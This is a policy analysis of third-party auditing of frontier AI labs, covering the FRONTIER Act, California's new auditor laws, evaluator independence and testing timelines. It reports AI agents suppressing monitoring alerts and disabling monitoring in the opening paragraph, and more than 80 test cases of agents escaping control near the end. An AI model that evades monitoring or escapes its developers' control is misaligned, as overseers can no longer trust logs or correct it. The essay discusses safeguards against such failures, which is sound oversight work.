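Access to records is useful only if the records are complete. In early October, OpenAI reported that AI agents it was using internally could suppress monitoring alerts and turn off monitoring, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). An auditor relying on the logs might find nothing wrong during hours when an agent was misbehaving. Developers could reduce this risk by sending a second copy of the logs to a system their agents cannot reach, and auditors could compare the two copies.

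Employees may know about problems that never appear in logs, but they need to feel safe talking to evaluators. By October OpenAI had dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe OpenAI fired them because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this, and outsiders cannot tell who is right. The FRONTIER Act would give verifiers access to staff but would not protect employees from retaliation for what they tell verifiers. Its sponsors could fix this by restoring the whistleblower protections from their June draft and extending them to conversations with auditors and verifiers.

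### How long a check takes

Apollo had three days with GPT-6 Astra, which left little time for long tests. The model's median successful attack on AISI's Zero Energy network took nearly two days, so an evaluator with three days could finish one run of that length and have little more than a day left to study it. Running many copies at once would produce more data but would not leave time to learn from the results and design a better second round.

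The EU Code's example of 20 business days is more realistic but still long compared with the gaps between releases. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra by early September and published the system card for GPT-6.2 on 17 November, about ten weeks later. Four weeks of testing would take up about 40 percent of that interval. If OpenAI keeps this pace, it will release one or two more major models during Apollo's four months. A verifier that reported every six months, the longest interval the FRONTIER Act allows, could miss two or three releases between reports.

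Embedded evaluators can partly solve this problem. They already know how a company trains and tests its models, so they can review a new one much faster than a team that arrives three days before release. They can also start during training, when the company can fix a fault more easily.

The model may also change after evaluators finish testing it. For example, a developer might give evaluators a version on 1 February, train the model for another week to make it more persistent on difficult tasks, and release it on 1 March. The added persistence could make the model more likely to get around restrictions, so the February results might be badly out of date.

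The FRONTIER Act's supplemental reports are meant to deal with such changes, but the bill does not require the developer to tell its verifier about them. The verifier can ask for information at any time, but it has to know what to ask for, and it might not learn of the extra training until the developer publishes its release report.

A simple remedy would be to require the developer to notify its verifier before releasing any new or retrained version. The release report could also include digital fingerprints of the tested and released versions, which are short codes computed from the model's files. Any change to the files changes the code, so a mismatch would show that the company had altered the model after testing. Most mismatches would be harmless, and the company could explain them in a sentence or two.

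### Too few auditors, and who pays them

Only a handful of groups audit AI developers, and most are small nonprofits, according to CNBC. Some, like METR, already work for more than one developer. AVERI, which wants to set standards for the field, had raised $7.5 million by January and was seeking $13 million to cover 14 staff, The Decoder reports. Demand is rising quickly because six companies have promised the White House to hire an external auditor by the end of December.

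Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to banking supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors in the largest banks. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs thinks the arrangement compares poorly. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Large banks, he argues, get teams of examiners with decades of established practice. He expects METR's researchers to spend most of their time just keeping up with internal documents. Bank examiners also work for the government, so a bank cannot choose them or end their contract.

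Big consulting firms have more staff but closer ties to the industry. Anthropic chose Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work directly. The two companies have run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. US law has similarly barred accounting firms since 2002 from selling many kinds of consulting to the public companies they audit.

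Anthropic's criteria reportedly call for evaluators that own no shares in the company and receive no funding from it (Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*). This is hard to reconcile with Anthropic paying Accenture, unless the criteria apply only to the top tier, where METR is so far the only evaluator.

The FRONTIER Act might not stop a developer from hiring a business partner for its compliance audit. It bars an auditor if either side has "a financial interest in the other", but it doesn't define the phrase. Accenture, for example, could argue that a joint sales effort with Anthropic gives it no stake in the company. Verifiers would face a stricter test, because the Under Secretary must find them independent of the whole AI industry. Accenture would probably fail that test. But a very strict official might also reject nonprofits with the right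 expertise, because many people in the field have worked for AI companies or accept donations from their employees. AVERI's donors, for example, include employees of leading developers.

A shortage of verifiers could also make it impossible for some developers to comply. The one-year deadline would start for every very large developer as soon as one licensed verifier had room for a client. If that verifier could take only one client and no others obtained licenses, four out of five such companies would be breaking the law and face penalties of up to $1 million a day each. Prosecutors might well leave them alone, but Congress could avoid relying on that by suspending the duty for any company that can show that every licensed verifier has turned it down.

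The bill tries to help the available verifiers do more assessments by letting them subcontract parts of the work to specialists, such as a small biosecurity group. The verifier must remain responsible for the result, and the specialists must follow the same rules on conflicts of interest and confidentiality. The Government Accountability Office would also report to Congress every year on how many verifiers exist, whether they can meet demand and what threatens their independence. It could recommend changes but not make them. Its first report would be due within a year of enactment, when there might be few licensed verifiers to study.

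Developers would still choose and pay their own verifiers. Congress could instead collect a fee from each developer and let the Under Secretary assign verifiers from the licensed list. The main danger is that an administration could send a hostile verifier to a company it disliked, though choosing verifiers at random from the qualified firms would make that difficult.

### California's rules for auditors

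Governor Newsom signed two laws on 9 September 2026 that regulate auditors rather than developers. From 1 January 2029, one of them, AB 1405, requires anyone who conducts a "covered AI audit" in California to register with the state's Government Operations Agency. The term covers audits of the controls, processes or systems that a company needs to comply with state law, so it would probably include a check of whether a developer had followed its SB 53 framework.

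Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that auditors may not take a job if a financial, business or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity. They may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, was materially responsible for the subject of the audit at the audited company. Accenture's joint business with Anthropic would be easier to challenge under this wording than under the FRONTIER Act's. Auditors must also keep their reports and supporting documents for ten years. The agency can remove an auditor from the register and refer violations to the Attorney General.

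SB 813 creates a voluntary second tier of auditors, which the state will designate as independent verification organizations. The FRONTIER Act uses the same name, but a California designation is separate from a federal license. To earn the designation, an auditor must show that it can assess AI risks and choose sound methods for doing so.

Neither law requires a developer to get an audit, but SB 813 offers an incentive. If someone sues over harm from a model, the fact that the developer obtained an audit under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. An article on Mondaq calls the meaning of this unclear but says courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. That could reward a company just for getting an audit, even if it ignored the findings. Judges would do better to consider what the auditor found and whether the company fixed any problems.

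Newsom shortened the timetable on 18 September. His order requires the agency to publish the criteria for the voluntary tier by 1 May 2027 and to open the auditor registry during 2027. (Mondaq gives both 1 May and 1 December as the registry deadline.) The order also calls for recommendations by 16 November on placing verifiers inside frontier companies and having them check safety frameworks and release reports. If California made either measure compulsory, it would go further than any state has so far.

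Federal preemption might not affect AB 1405 and SB 813, because Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act would bar new state obligations on developers, while these two laws regulate auditors. California could therefore lose the power to require an audit but still decide who may perform one.

### The industry's case on cost and delay

OpenAI supported both California bills, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed them. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the alliance objected to the state creating its own auditing system while national and international standards were still developing, arguing that this could add to regulatory fragmentation. The objection is reasonable, because a developer might have to pay for three audits of the same framework if California, Illinois and the Commerce Department each approved different methods. SB 813 reduces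 this risk by directing the agency to accept work that a company has already done for substantially similar requirements.

Auditors' fees are probably not a serious burden for the largest companies. Thirty auditors at $500,000 each would cost $15 million a year, while Anthropic's annual revenue was running above $47 billion in May. Delay could cost much more. If a new model would raise that revenue by 10 percent, holding it back for two weeks would cost about $180 million. With so few qualified evaluators, a two-week queue is easy to imagine, and it would also delay safety improvements.

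Still, most of the proposals would not create such a queue, because they don't make a release depend on a finished check. Delay is a stronger argument against requiring approval before every release than against requiring audits. Security is a more general concern, because each outsider with employee-level access could leak a company's secrets or lose a laptop. A developer can therefore reasonably insist on background checks and on-site review, and the FRONTIER Act allows such precautions.

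### What the public and the state can find out

The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex began when the Midas Project, a small group with no inside access, compared two published documents. Publication can therefore expose a possible violation even when no official is looking. But the group could not examine the tests or expert judgments OpenAI relied on, so it could not determine whether there was a violation.

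Audits would give the public more information, but parts of the reports could be withheld. The FRONTIER Act allows the developer's "risk-prevention mechanisms" to be redacted from a verifier's report, which could remove much of what readers would need to judge whether the safeguards work. If a federal or state attorney general thinks a redaction is too broad, the Under Secretary must review it within 30 days. Journalists and researchers cannot ask for that review, and they could not get the full report from the Under Secretary through a freedom-of-information request because the bill exempts it.

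The voluntary agreements are better than the bill in one respect, because they let METR and Apollo tell the public how redactions affected their reports. The bill gives verifiers no express right to do so. Congress could let each verifier publish a one-page statement on whether the redacted report fairly represents its findings.

Even state officials can struggle to get information. California sued OpenAI on 16 November, four months after the breach of Hugging Face that prompted the suit. The state's complaint cites more than 80 cases, all reported by OpenAI, in which agents escaped the company's control during tests (IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026)). The Attorney General's office had sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena but says the company still has not answered its detailed questions (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI,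 alleges it endangered the public* (2026)). OpenAI says it has engaged constructively with the office and that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has ruled on the claims.

The press accounts describe claims of unfair competition and public nuisance rather than a direct claim under SB 53, although an unfair competition claim can be based on violations of other laws. The state is asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each of the two named defendants, the total penalty would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and change its practices, and both would probably matter more to the company than the penalty.

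The state may have learned so little earlier partly because SB 53 generally requires a report on loss of control only if someone dies or is injured. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that in August OpenAI asked California to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation and to make developers monitor them for serious incidents. Newsom's September order also sought advice on broader reporting of loss of control. Unless the state makes such a change, a company that loses control of an agent during a test can often wait for a subpoena before telling California, as long as nobody is hurt.
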